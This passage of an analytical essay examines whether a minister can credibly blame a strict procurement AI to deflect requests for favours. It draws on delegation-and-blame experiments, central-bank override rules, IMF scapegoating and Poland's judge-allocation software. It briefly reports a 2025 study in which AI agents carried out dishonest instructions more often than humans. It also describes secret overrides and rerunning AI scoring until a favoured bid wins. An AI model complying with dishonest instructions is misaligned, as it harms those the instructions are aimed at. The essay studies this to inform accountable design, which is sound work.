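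But the model also overstates the override's value in another way, because it includes only the risk of exposure when she uses it, and people who know a secret can reveal it years later. If each of them has a 1% chance of talking in any year, and the leader favours two new people every year, the value falls from 594 to about 394, less than a true constraint would give her. The figure of 594 holds only if she favours the same two friends every time.

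She would have another reason to keep the circle small. Suppose the yearly saving of 50 comes from ten allies, at 5 each. Once she does one of them a favour, the excuse stops working on him, and she loses 5 a year from next year, or 45 in today's terms. A single favour worth 10 would not make up for that, even if nobody ever talks. Doing the same ally a favour worth 10 every year would be worth 100 in today's terms and might justify the loss.

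### If the allies have doubts from the start

So far we have assumed that the leader receives the full 50 a year from the first day, although nobody has checked her claim. Allies who think every politician has a back door would give her less.

If her allies believe only what an outsider has verified, the override earns her just the two favours, or 20 a year. That is worth 200 even if the override never leaks, compared with 500 for a constraint her allies have reason to believe. In that case, a leader who can get her AI properly checked should do so and give up the override.

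If no outside check is available, nobody believes the excuse, so an honest leader with a strict AI gains nothing from it. An override would still give her 20 a year, so she will keep one, and her allies will be right to doubt her. Katz reached much the same conclusion about hidden contracts.

Partial belief is unstable. Suppose allies only partly believe the leader, so an unverified excuse saves her 25 a year instead of 50. A true but unverified constraint is then worth 250, so she has less to lose from a leak, and the break-even risk rises from about 2.2% to about 4.5%. More leaders would find an override worthwhile, and allies who understood this would believe them even less.

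Allies' doubt also makes a verified constraint more attractive by comparison. Even an override that could never leak would beat a verified constraint only if the unverified excuse still saved the leader at least 30 of the original 50 a year. She would do better still with an override that the outside check fails to find, because her allies would believe her and she would still have the favours.

### An override at a fixed price

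The minister needs some discretion to respond to a flood, but full discretion exposes her to every request. Lohmann proposed a middle course in a 1992 model of central banks. Governments are tempted to create surprise inflation because it temporarily raises employment. Workers and firms expect this and set higher wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff's 1985 solution was to hand monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But such a banker does too little when a serious shock hits.

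In Lohmann's model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can override the banker by accepting a fixed amount of political damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage is 30. If a mild recession makes looser policy worth 20 to the government, it leaves the banker alone. If a crisis makes looser policy worth 100, the government would override a banker who kept policy tight. The banker foresees this and loosens policy just enough that overriding would gain the government no more than 30. The government therefore never has to override, and the country gets low inflation in ordinary times and some help in a crisis.

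A penalty of 30 for using the override would stop the minister from granting a favour worth 10 but allow her to act in an emergency worth 100. A central banker notices political pressure and gives way a little, but an AI with fixed refusals does not, so the minister would have to use the override and incur the penalty. A developer could train the AI to yield when an official insists hard enough, but officials can also insist on behalf of their friends. A fixed penalty also allows anything that is important enough to the minister, including a favour worth 100. Lohmann's later work on audiences suggests a better arrangement, in which informed observers punish an override that helped a friend and forgive one that reopened a flooded road.

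A secret override removes most of this protection. With a 2% chance of exposure, the leader's expected loss falls from 30 to 0.6, so even minor favours become worth granting.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that governments can carry out the plan even when the override is public. They find it implausible that a government could precisely choose both the banker's preferences and the penalty for an override, as Lohmann's result requires. The public must also believe that the government would step in during a crisis but not otherwise. People will disagree about what counts as "extreme economic circumstances", the phrase in the British clause, so an opportunistic government can override too often.

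They prefer an independent committee whose members serve overlapping terms, with no government override. In their model, members who would like more inflation often vote against it early in their terms to build a reputation for toughness, but they stop doing so when a shock is large enough. A ministry could likewise let a panel whose members took office under different governments decide on exceptions. The minister could then truthfully say that neither the AI nor the panel answers to her, and the magnate would have to try to influence the panel instead.

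### Whether delegation only moves the problem

*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (McCallum, 1995) raised a more basic objection. A government that cannot trust itself to keep inflation low might sign a contract that penalises the central bank for inflation. But the same government has to enforce the contract, and it will be tempted not to when inflation suits it. McCallum concluded that such contracts "merely relocate" the problem. Similarly, if the law lets only an independent agency change the AI but the minister can replace the agency's head, the magnate will ask her to do that instead.

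In *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, Jensen (1997) finds that delegating monetary policy does not solve the credibility problem if the government can change the arrangement at no cost. In the model, making the central banker costly to replace improves poor outcomes but makes the ideal policy less credible, so making an arrangement harder to undo does not fully solve the problem.

The usual reply is that undoing a delegation can be slower or harder than breaking a promise. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions can delay a change to the contract, reduce the gain from it or prevent it. Delay alone may be enough. Rogoff observed that even a charter the legislature can revoke is useful if revoking it takes time, because a surprise in monetary policy has only short-lived effects. If a tender closes in three months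 and changing the AI takes six, the minister can't change it in time to help the magnate. The six-month delay would matter much less if he wanted a 20-year toll concession that she could award next year.

Rogoff also took seriously the possibility that an independent central bank is a "mere veil", which the government would overrule as soon as the bank got in its way. If everyone in the legislature wanted to reverse the bank's decision, nobody would use procedure to stall. Independence therefore needs someone who would lose if the bank were overruled. In a road tender, the other bidders would lose from an override, but they can object only if they hear about it. A coalition partner may also have reason to object. Two studies summarised in Perino's *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (2008) found that delegation makes commitments more credible when several actors with different interests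 can veto a change.

Perino then assumes that undoing a delegation costs exactly as much as undoing a specific promise, which is the assumption most favourable to McCallum. In the model, a government promises to pay a firm if it completes a project. Once the project is finished, the government would rather keep the money. It can write its promise into law at a cost, and it must pay the same cost again to get out of it, so the firm believes only promises that would cost less to keep than to break. The law can either fix the payment or let a bureaucrat decide it.

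If everyone knows in advance what the project will be worth, McCallum is right and the bureaucrat adds nothing. If the value is uncertain, a bureaucrat who responds to new information can pay less for a project that turns out badly. The government then loses less flexibility by binding itself, so it chooses a stronger commitment. A bureaucrat who ignores new information is again no better than a fixed rule.

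An AI that applies a rigid checklist does little for the minister that a law could not do. An AI that could recognise exceptions such as a flood or a misplaced decimal point would leave her with fewer honest reasons for an override, so she could more safely make it harder to override. But outsiders would find its decisions harder to check, and the magnate would try to make his request look like one of the exceptions.

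Politicians can abolish the independent institutions they create, but Lohmann argues that they are deterred by the people watching, who may punish a politician for interfering. Dismissing a central banker tends to make front-page news, whereas few voters know that their central bank has a monetary target. Changes to a government AI also vary in how visible they are. Journalists would notice if the minister sacked the head of the agency that controls it, but nobody outside the ministry would see an edit to its system prompt unless they received a record of every change.

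## Laboratory experiments: do people believe a claimed delegation?

A minister who blames the AI for her own decision is betting that her backer will believe her, or at least not hold it against her. Economists have studied similar bets in the laboratory, mostly with students dividing small sums of money. Many use the ultimatum game, in which, as in the earlier $6 example, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Responders often turn down offers below a fifth of the total, so a proposer who wants to keep most of the money would benefit from an excuse.

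### A game with room for a lie

Sutan and Vranceanu (2016), in *Lying about delegation*, recruited 255 students at a business school in Dijon and put them in groups of three: a proposer, a responder and a possible delegate whom the proposer could blame. Each group had 200 points, worth €4, to divide. The students played nine rounds with changing partners and took each role three times.

A proposer could make a fair offer openly or let the delegate decide what to offer. He could also make a poor offer himself and tell the responder that the delegate had made it (false delegation). In that case, the delegate did nothing and received 10 points for being the scapegoat. The responder saw the offer and the message but could not check whether the message was true.

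| What happened | Message | Proposer | Delegate | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer makes a fair offer | Not delegated | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Delegate makes a poor offer | Delegated | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Delegate makes a fair offer | Delegated | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Proposer makes a poor offer and blames the delegate | Delegated | 160 | 10 | 30 |

The rules did not let proposers make a poor offer and admit to it, so those who wanted more than 120 points had to lie or hope that a real delegate would be ruthless. The number of lies therefore partly measures how many people wanted the extra money.

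One group of students played without messages, so they could not lie. Because only a delegate could make a poor offer in this version, a responder who was offered 30 points knew that the delegation was real. A second group played the game as described above. In the third group, the delegate could refuse to be a scapegoat, and the proposer then had to make the fair offer openly.

| | No lying possible | Lying possible | Lying possible, scapegoat can refuse |
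|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers who really delegated | 39% | 20% | 25% |
| Proposers who chose an open, fair offer | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| Proposers who chose false delegation | – | 43% | 53% |
| Poor offers that responders accepted | 66% | 72% | 83–87% |
| Average points from real delegation | 95 | 100 | 115 |
| Average points from an open, fair offer | 115.2 | 114 | 120 |
| Average points from choosing false delegation | – | 115.2 | 129.8 |

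The rise in acceptance from 66% to 72% is not statistically significant, but it is surprising that acceptance did not fall. When lying was possible, responders received 148 poor offers with a message that the delegate had decided, and 116 of those messages (78%) were false. The excuse still worked about as well as it did when it was always true.

Sutan and Vranceanu recorded what responders accepted, not what they believed. Responders may have believed what they read, or they may not have cared much whether it was true, since turning down a poor offer meant giving up 30 points. In a simpler two-player game with no delegate to blame, responders still accepted 54% of poor offers, so the excuse may account for only a modest part of the acceptance. The comparison is rough because the proposer kept 170 points in that game.

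### When the scapegoat can refuse

When delegates could refuse to be scapegoats, 19% of those asked did so and gave up their 10 points. This did not reduce the number of successful lies, because more proposers tried to lie. The share of rounds with a false claim stayed at about 42%. One likely reason more proposers tried is that they lost nothing if the delegate refused. They then had to make the fair offer, which earned them the same 120 points as being honest from the start.

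Responders accepted far more of the poor offers: 87% when the delegate had really decided and 83% when the proposer had lied. They could not tell these cases apart, so the difference is presumably chance. Sutan and Vranceanu suggest that responders expected someone in the chain to have been honest.

Responders accepted about 13 percentage points more of the poor offers in the version with refusals, but the refusals hardly justified that much more trust. If 19% of scapegoats had refused and everyone had otherwise behaved as in the version without refusals, the share of false messages among the poor offers would have fallen from 78% to 75%. It actually fell to 68%, largely because real delegates also made more poor offers. Responders therefore still heard a false excuse about two times in three.

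An AI with a reputation for refusing could therefore make the minister's excuse more believable whether or not it is true. If the magnate has read that the procurement AI turns down officials, he may more readily believe "the AI decided" on a day when she made the decision herself. Sutan and Vranceanu advise officials who want to use false delegation to give their delegates the option of refusing. They add that this requires a pool of possible delegates. If there is only one candidate, as with the European Union for its member governments, they expect acceptance closer to the lower figure. A ministry with a single procurement AI looks more like that case.

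The students' refusal also differs from a procurement AI's, because they declined to lend their names to a lie, while the AI declines to change a score. The minister can falsely blame the AI without its consent, even if it would never have rigged the tender. A record of what the AI decided, kept by someone who would contradict her if she lied, would protect her backer better.

### How far to trust the result

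Each student made several decisions and met many of the others, so one person's behaviour could affect a lot of the data. Sutan and Vranceanu warn that the observations are not strictly independent and call their statistical tests "no more than a very rough check". Only 66 people, in two sessions, played the version in which scapegoats could refuse, so the jump in acceptance might be partly due to who happened to take part.

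The rewards for lying were also tiny. When scapegoats could not refuse, a lie earned on average 1.2 points (about 2 euro cents) more than an open, fair offer. When they could refuse, it earned about 10 points (20 cents) more. Still, many people lied for these small amounts, and others made the fair offer even when a lie paid better.

Liars could not be caught in any version of the experiment. Sutan and Vranceanu think that even a small expected punishment might discourage them, and the payoffs support this. If caught liars earned nothing for that round and responders accepted as many offers as before, a 1% chance of being caught would have wiped out the advantage of lying when scapegoats could not refuse. It would have taken about a 9% chance when scapegoats could refuse. The minister may gain far more from a lie than these students did, so she might accept a much greater risk.

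### Delegates who plainly serve the proposer

An excuse can work even when the responder can see that the proposer is behind the offer. Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers in an ultimatum game got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether using one was required or optional. Sutan and Vranceanu report that 73% of proposers used a delegate when it was optional. Sloof and von Siemens (2015) point out in *Decision Initiation, Decision Implementation, and the Allocation of Decision Rights* that the proposers openly paid their delegates to make unfair offers. The delegates did not tie the proposers' hands, so the gain came from something other than commitment.

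It may have come partly from sympathy. The delegate also lost money if the responder turned down the offer, and responders may have been reluctant to hurt a third person. A procurement AI has no wages to lose, so the minister could not count on such sympathy.

The cost of the delegate also mattered. Fershtman and Gneezy paid delegates on top of the sum that the players divided, while Sutan and Vranceanu took the payment out of that sum. In Sutan and Vranceanu's version without lying, only 39% of proposers delegated, and those who did earned less on average than those who made the fair offer themselves. Blaming someone else is less attractive if it means giving up part of the gain or losing control of the decision. Much of the appeal of falsely claiming to have delegated is that the proposer keeps that control.

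Other experiments found no such advantage. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (2015), Choy, Hamman and colleagues had proposers hire agents who competed for the work. Offers were higher when proposers had to use an agent than when they made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues concluded that the results of delegation can depend heavily on the agents' contracts and on the responders' power to say no.

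*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) comes closer to the question of tied hands. In this online experiment, an agent with no stake in the outcome made the offer. Some agents had to pass on the proposer's figure, some had to stay above or below a limit the proposer set, and others could offer whatever they liked. Responders knew which arrangement applied but not what the proposer had asked for. The lowest offer they would accept hardly differed between the arrangements, so the agent's freedom apparently mattered little to them. But with only 40 people recruited for each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

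That suggests a detailed account of the AI's independence may not soften a minister's refusal. But the responders only had to decide whether an amount of money was acceptable. They could not put pressure on the agent, so they had no use for information about how it would respond to pressure. The magnate can apply pressure, so it matters a great deal to him who can change the answer.

### Who gets the blame

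People can accept a poor offer and still blame the person behind it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame more directly by letting people spend points to punish each other. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. One student, called the dictator because the others could not veto the decision, could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split, with 9 points each for himself and a potential delegate and 1 point each for two receivers. He could also let the delegate choose between these two splits. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the others.

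When the dictator chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish them, compared with 17% when nobody could. Delegating earned a dictator an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split himself and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

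When other students played the game ten times with changing partners, receivers did not start to punish delegating dictators more. The dictators, though, learned to delegate more often, doing so in 66% of the last five rounds, up from 53% in the first five.

These receivers always knew who had made the choice, so their behaviour is evidence about how people respond to true excuses. It suggests that a minister with a strict AI could escape much of the blame for its decisions. But the delegate in Zurich could have chosen a fair option, whereas a minister might leave the AI without one, for example by writing criteria that only her friends' firms can meet.

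Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, tested a similar arrangement. The dictator could divide $20 equally or choose one of two unfair splits, which gave $9 each to the dictator and the delegate, $2 to one receiver and nothing to the other. If the dictator delegated, the delegate could choose only between the two unfair splits, and so could decide only which receiver got the $2.

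Delegating still shifted some blame. In an earlier version of the study, in *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups* (Oexl 2012), receivers took an average of $2.58 from dictators who chose an unfair split themselves and $1.92 from those who delegated. The delegate's average loss rose from $0.95 to $1.72 when the dictator delegated. The dictator's punishment fell by only about a quarter, compared with more than two-thirds in Zurich. The two experiments differ in other ways, but people seem to blame a dictator somewhat more when he has ruled out the fair choice in advance.

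By that measure, a losing bidder who knew the minister had rigged the criteria might still be a little less angry with her than if she had picked the winner herself.

Of the 40 dictators in this experiment, 15 delegated and 13 chose an unfair split directly, although delegating had the higher expected payoff ($7.08 against $6.25). The 13 seemed aware of this benefit. Among the few dictators whose expectations Oexl and Grossman measured, those who chose directly expected to save more by delegating than those who delegated did. Oexl and Grossman suspect that passing the dirty work to someone else may "feel wrong", but this is little more than a guess, because they had beliefs from only eight dictators who chose an unfair outcome.

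### Blaming a machine

Some of these experiments used a scapegoat that, like an AI, was not a person. In another version of the Zurich game, the dictator could leave the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from him, against 4.64 when he had chosen the unfair split himself. The die reduced his punishment by about 36%, roughly half the reduction from a human delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold only other people responsible, not chance.

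In one version of Oexl and Grossman's experiment, the delegate pressed a button and a computer then picked one of the two unfair splits at random. The dictator's average punishment fell from $2.17 to $1.64, but the delegate's hardly rose, so the two together were punished less. This version had only 32 receivers, and the fall in the dictator's punishment is statistically significant on some tests but not others.

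A procurement AI falls between the delegate and the die. Like the delegate, it can tell a good bid from a bad one and give reasons. But the minister bought it and can probably switch it off, and a backer who sees it as the minister's tool can only be angry with her. If the results for the die carry over, she would escape less blame by pointing to an AI than by pointing to an independent official. She might escape more by pointing to the people who control the AI, such as a foreign developer or an outside panel.

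Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) that comes close to false delegation to a machine. Chance sometimes imposed an unfavourable outcome on the recipient, who could not tell whether it came from chance or from the dictator. Dictators tended to choose that outcome themselves when it could be blamed on chance. They did not need to lie, because the recipient knew that chance might be responsible. A minister whose AI is known to make odd decisions could exploit the same doubt by saying nothing.

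The human scapegoats in Dijon refused 19% of the time, and an AI may refuse less often. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), people instructed human and AI agents in tasks where cheating paid. The AI agents were far more likely than the human ones to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but the magnate would still have reason to doubt that an AI will refuse just because it is an AI, and to ask what this one does when an official pressures it.

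### From students to political allies

The people in these games reacted to an outcome and never had to decide whether to ask for a favour. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether an excuse softens anger, but almost none on whether it deters requests. A responder who suspects a lie may as well take the 30 points, whereas a magnate with the same suspicion will press harder because he might get the contract.

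A backer also deals with the same minister repeatedly, whereas the students changed partners after every round. Repetition should make a false excuse much harder to sustain. In the Dijon game with lying but no refusals, there was a 78% chance that a single poor offer blamed on a delegate was the proposer's own. Suppose a responder could follow one proposer for five rounds, and each proposer either always lied or always really delegated. Real delegates made the poor offer 59% of the time, so they would make five in a row only about 7% of the time. After five poor offers, the responder should be 97% sure that the proposer was lying. A backer who loses five tenders in a row and hears the AI blamed each time can make a similar calculation, though he would also have to allow for the possibility that his bids were bad.

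But repetition also gives an ally more ways to retaliate, which makes a true excuse more valuable. In Sloof and von Siemens's experiment, workers decided how much effort to put into a project, on a scale from 0 to 10. When workers picked the project that suited their manager best, because they knew too little about the alternatives, they put in about 9. When a fully informed manager picked the same project, they put in only 5 to 6.3. They seem to have resented the manager for not choosing a project that was better for them. The magnate may likewise keep funding a minister who was unable to help him, but quietly cut back his support if the minister could have helped and chose not to.

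The minister would also lose some gratitude if the AI got the credit for decisions her allies like. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving credit*, found that people rewarded someone more for making a fair decision personally than for having a delegate make it. If the magnate's firm wins a tender on its merits, he will feel less grateful to her than if she had signed the award herself.

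Neutral wording is another limitation. Most of these students divided points among players with labels such as "A" and "B", with no mention of corruption. In *Attribution of responsibility for corrupt decisions*, Montero, Possajennikov and Verbel (2024) compared neutral wording with corruption wording among 1,167 students. One player could pay a second player 20 points for a service worth 40, which made a third player lose 40. Some groups read that this was a bribe between a citizen and a public official, while others read only about participants A and B. Victims or bystanders then rated the players' conduct.

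Participants judged the same deal more harshly when the instructions called it corrupt, and the wording especially affected bystanders, who had lost nothing. They also blamed officials more than citizens, whoever had proposed the bribe. The neutral games may therefore understate how angry voters would be with a minister who rigged a tender, and the magnate could expect less blame than the minister. In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, Hill (2015) made the related objection that these experiments measure blame only indirectly, through people's reactions to unequal divisions of money.

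Unlike a victim or a bystander, the magnate wants the minister to break the rules and is angry only if she won't do it for him. No one in these games played that part. An experiment closer to his situation would keep the same pairs together for many rounds and let one player pay to ask the other for an improper favour. The other player could blame a computer, truthfully or not, and the one who asked would sometimes find out later whether the excuse was true. Researchers could then tell whether the excuse deters anyone by counting requests rather than points taken in punishment.

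## Older institutions: what open and hidden overrides did

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. But for decades politicians have blamed outside constraints in front of allies who deal with them for years, with far more at stake than a few euros. The most useful cases for the minister are central banks that a government can overrule only in public, loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the software that assigns cases to judges in Poland.

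### Central banks that ministers can overrule in public

A property developer who funds the governing party may want lower interest rates before an election. In most rich countries, the finance minister can reply that the central bank sets them. The Fraser Institute's *Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* compares parts of the state by their independence from politicians and places central banks near the independent end, fairly close to the courts. Provincial highways departments are at the other extreme, and some of them keep the roads smooth in areas that support the governing party and leave potholes elsewhere. A minister of public works who says "my hands are tied" therefore needs more evidence to be believed than a finance minister.

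New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 required the bank to keep prices stable, and the minister and the governor agreed on a published inflation target. Under section 12, the Governor-General could, on the minister's advice, order the bank to pursue a different economic objective instead for up to twelve months. The minister had to publish the order and put it before Parliament. The old targets then lapsed, and the minister and the governor had to agree on new ones that fitted the order. The 1990 targets, printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices*, included a clause covering such an order. They also required the bank to publish an alternative price index every quarter and ensure that reputable outsiders could verify the calculation.

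Canada has a similar rule in section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act. The finance minister and the governor must consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister can, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive. The directive must set out a specific policy for a specified period, and the bank must obey it. The minister must publish it at once in the official gazette and lay it before Parliament within fifteen days.

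No New Zealand government ever used section 12, and no Canadian government has issued a directive. A finance minister who issued such an order would become responsible for the result, because it has to state what the bank must do. The governor might resign in protest, and lenders who feared inflation could demand higher interest, which would defeat the order's purpose.

Canada's power to overrule its central bank also took an excuse away from ministers. In the late 1950s, ministers answered complaints about tight money by saying the bank was responsible. The governor, James Coyne, resigned in 1961 after the government tried to remove him through an act of Parliament. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the bank but would have to do it openly, and Parliament wrote this into law in 1967. Since then, a finance minister who dislikes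 the bank's policy but issues no directive has in effect accepted it.

A voter who is told "my hands are tied" can therefore ask the minister to sign a directive. So can the developer, since an order to cut interest rates would not mention him. The magnate wants a contract that nobody will connect with his donation, so he cannot ask for a public directive. A public override should thus protect a minister better against improper requests than against respectable ones.

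Publicity may not have stopped every government from interfering, since governments may have had easier ways than an override to get what they wanted. In 1996, for example, a new coalition in New Zealand widened the inflation target from 0–2% to 0–3% with the governor's agreement, a change that was public but less dramatic than an override. A minister can also telephone the governor, or wait for the governor's term to end and appoint someone more obliging. In Lohmann's model, the government never uses its override, because the banker gives way just enough in a crisis.

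### IMF loans: who wanted the conditions?

The IMF lends to governments in instalments as they meet conditions such as cutting a deficit or ending a subsidy. The government sets out its promises in a letter of intent, usually after negotiating them with IMF staff. Readers of a published letter can see what the government must do, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the IMF insisted on a condition or the finance minister asked for it.

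In a 2003 book on IMF programmes, Vreeland argued that some governments want the conditions attached to the loans. A president may want to cut spending when parliament does not. Once the cut is a condition of a loan, rejecting it also means losing the money and alarming other lenders, so some opponents will give way. One of his examples is Uruguay, whose government signed an agreement in 1990 although it had plenty of foreign reserves.

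Vreeland modelled which countries entered IMF programmes and corrected the comparison of growth with and without programmes for this, because governments tend to turn to the IMF when their economies are already in trouble. Governments with more political will to reform may also be more likely to sign, and their economies might have grown faster anyway. Vreeland separately compared labour's share of income from manufacturing.

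According to Stone's (2004) summary, Vreeland found that IMF programmes reduced growth and shifted income away from the poor, and argued that governments joined them to benefit the owners of capital. Owners can gain even when the economy shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they receive 40% of a total income of 100. If a programme cuts the total to 98 but raises their share to 43%, their income rises from 40 to about 42. A leader who depends on the owners would have a reason to sign and then blame the IMF.

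But the pattern does not show who wanted the policies. Income would also shift towards owners if IMF staff had forced them on reluctant governments. Cases such as Uruguay are better evidence of motive, because a government that doesn't need the money probably wants something else from the agreement.

Smith and Vreeland looked instead at how long leaders stayed in office. If the IMF is a useful scapegoat, leaders with IMF programmes should last longer than similar leaders without them. Smith and Vreeland expected the effect to vary with a country's political institutions and the circumstances in which the leader sought the loan. A leader who signs in a deep crisis can more plausibly claim to have had no choice than one who signs in a good year.

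Such studies have produced conflicting results. Williams extended Smith and Vreeland's theory and found, unlike them, that authoritarian leaders were more likely to take IMF loans and stayed in office longer when they did. Democratic leaders were more willing to face a crisis without the IMF. Williams attributes the authoritarian leaders' longer survival to their stronger hold on power after the reforms. If that is right, they stayed in office for reasons other than anyone believing an excuse.

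A study of leaders' survival in office can't easily show whether supporters blamed the IMF or stopped asking for favours, because it records only whether the leader kept the job. Comparing leaders who sign with those who don't is also difficult, because leaders choose whether to sign, and those who expect to fall may be the most desperate for a loan. *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, an abstract from 2026, still describes the mechanisms behind scapegoating as little known, and Abouharb and Reinsberg make a similar complaint about the political consequences of scapegoating in *Scapegoating The IMF*.

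Public conditions may also be weaker than they look. Stone reports that 35 African countries spent a combined 205.5 years in IMF programmes from 1990, or about 45% of the time on average. In Stone's analysis, the IMF enforced its conditions less strictly on countries that had influence with rich donor governments. An ally who knew this would not accept "the IMF won't let me" from a president with influence in Paris or Washington, and would instead ask him to seek help from those governments.

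The minister can resemble a government that asked for its own conditions. Suppose her magnate finds out that she asked the developer to make the AI so strict. If she really can't change it now, he still gains nothing by asking her to rig the tender. But he knows she chose to be unable to help him, and he may resent that almost as much as a refusal. So a constraint can deter requests even when the leader secretly chose it, but it shifts blame only while the allies think someone else chose it.

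### Poland's lottery for judges

Before 2018, clerks in Polish courts numbered incoming cases and gave each to the next judge on a list (Pytlewska, 2020). If some judges had too much work, the head of the division changed the order. Lawmakers decided that this did not guarantee impartiality, and in 2017 they required a random draw instead. The System of Random Allocation of Cases (SLPS, from its Polish initials) started operating in January 2018.

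The draw was meant to stop court officials from choosing judges, but the Ministry of Justice ran the software, so the government controlled the safeguard. Judges nicknamed it "ziobrolotek", after the justice minister at the time, Zbigniew Ziobro, and the Polish lottery Totolotek.

The Moje Państwo Foundation, a transparency group then called ePaństwo, asked for the algorithm in 2017, while the ministry was still testing the system. A Warsaw court dismissed its claim in September 2018, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland* (2022). The foundation won its appeal in 2021, when the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a step-by-step description of how the system picks a judge is public information, even though a computer carries out the steps.

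The court left open whether the source code is public information too, as Joanna Mazur notes in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*. Another group, Sieć Obywatelska, asked for the code and lost in the lower court. The judges feared that publishing it would help outsiders interfere with the draw, as the group recounts in *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. They thought auditors should inspect the system instead.

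After the foundation's victory, the ministry published 46 pages of text and diagrams. Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed them for the foundation, could follow how the algorithm worked and thought a programmer could rebuild it. But he warned in the Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) that the description did not show what was running on the ministry's computer. Someone could have altered the code, tampered with the random numbers or repeated a draw until it produced the judge they wanted. The description also mentioned a slider labelled "Exclude from the draw" but did not make clear who controlled it.

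Repeating the draw would be an especially easy way to cheat. Suppose a court has 17 judges with equal chances of being drawn, and an official would be happy with any of three. A single draw gives him one of the three 18% of the time. If he can draw ten times and keep the result he likes, his chance rises to about 86%, even though every draw is random. The minister's staff could do the same with an AI whose scores vary slightly from one run to the next. They could score the bids repeatedly and keep a run in which the magnate's firm wins, without ever asking the AI to do anything it would refuse.

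Żankowski proposed publishing the inputs, such as the list of judges and the share of cases each should receive, and taking the random numbers from a public source, such as that day's lottery results. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and check that it picks the same judge, and an official could not get a different judge by running it again. This would also ease much of the Warsaw court's worry about publishing the code, since nobody knows the lottery numbers in advance. But it would work only if the court fixed the inputs before the lottery and could not quietly remove a judge from the list.

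### What audits and courts found

An early audit by Poland's Supreme Audit Office found, in the passage Joanna Mazur quotes, that defects and missing functions had kept the system from assigning cases to judges randomly and evenly. The passage describes poor work rather than cheating. The ministry later acknowledged that errors in the first year had seriously affected which judges got which cases.

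In a November 2025 letter to Parliament, deputy justice minister Dariusz Mazur (2025) listed nine faults the ministry had found since December 2023. A case could go into the draw a second time if someone had switched off its category. A particular sequence of steps could reduce a panel of three judges to one, though the ministry knew of no court where this had happened. Mazur described the recent faults as minor but said court staff would always have to enter some settings by hand. He also announced a security audit that would cover the source code and was due to end in January 2026.

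No audit or court seems to have published proof that anyone used the software to steer a case. But that is weak evidence that no one did when outsiders can't see the code or all the inputs, because a rigged draw might leave the same public record as an honest one.

A case from Warsaw shows how little outsiders can infer from the results. When a judge moved to another division, the court put 100 of her cases back into the draw. Rzeczpospolita's *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE* reports that 56 of them went to one of the 17 judges taking part. With equal chances, that judge would have received about six, and getting 56 by luck would be practically impossible. The result does not prove cheating, because the system does not always give judges equal chances. The Polish government's published description includes an adjustment for judges'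 workloads, which might explain the result. Someone with the full inputs could check, but the judge who received the cases could not. She asked the EU Court of Justice whether a court formed in this way was lawful.

The court's adviser, Advocate General Spielmann, was more worried that before the draw, the governing body of the first judge's court had released her from her cases without giving reasons. She had asked for this, but TVN24's *Sprawa odsunięcia sędzi. Opinia rzecznika TSUE* reports his view that such consent may come from pressure by superiors. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* argues that a random draw can make an improper removal look legitimate, because the new judge appears to have been chosen by chance. In the same way, an AI could fairly score the bids that remain after an official has disqualified the magnate's strongest competitor.

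Spielmann did not think the ministry had to publish the source code, because the description of the algorithm and the reports on individual draws gave enough transparency. In its ruling of 15 October 2026, the Court accepted that the new judge's court was independent and impartial, even if she had no way to challenge the reassignment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). It also said the system should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

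This may be a reasonable standard for a court, which needs grounds to treat a judgment as unlawful. The magnate needs much less, since even a small chance of a back door gives him a reason to ask. An earlier EU ruling should worry him more. Polish law had stopped appeal courts from checking whether a reassignment broke the rules, and in 2024 the Court found that a blanket ban on such checks violates EU law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Sprawa C-197/23, S. (Zmiana składu sądu)*, 2025). A losing litigant has a strong reason to look for irregularities, and an appeal court can overturn the result.

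### A new minister and the old draw

The two sides of the dispute swapped roles after the opposition won the 2023 election. According to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), the new government's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, alleged in October 2025, citing IT specialists, that one person in the ministry could decide who got which case under the old system. Żurek had just signed an order that kept the draw for the lead judge on a panel of three but let court officials choose the other two. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) noted that the justice ministry selects the heads of the courts. The ministry replied that officials must follow open rules, such as taking judges in alphabetical order.

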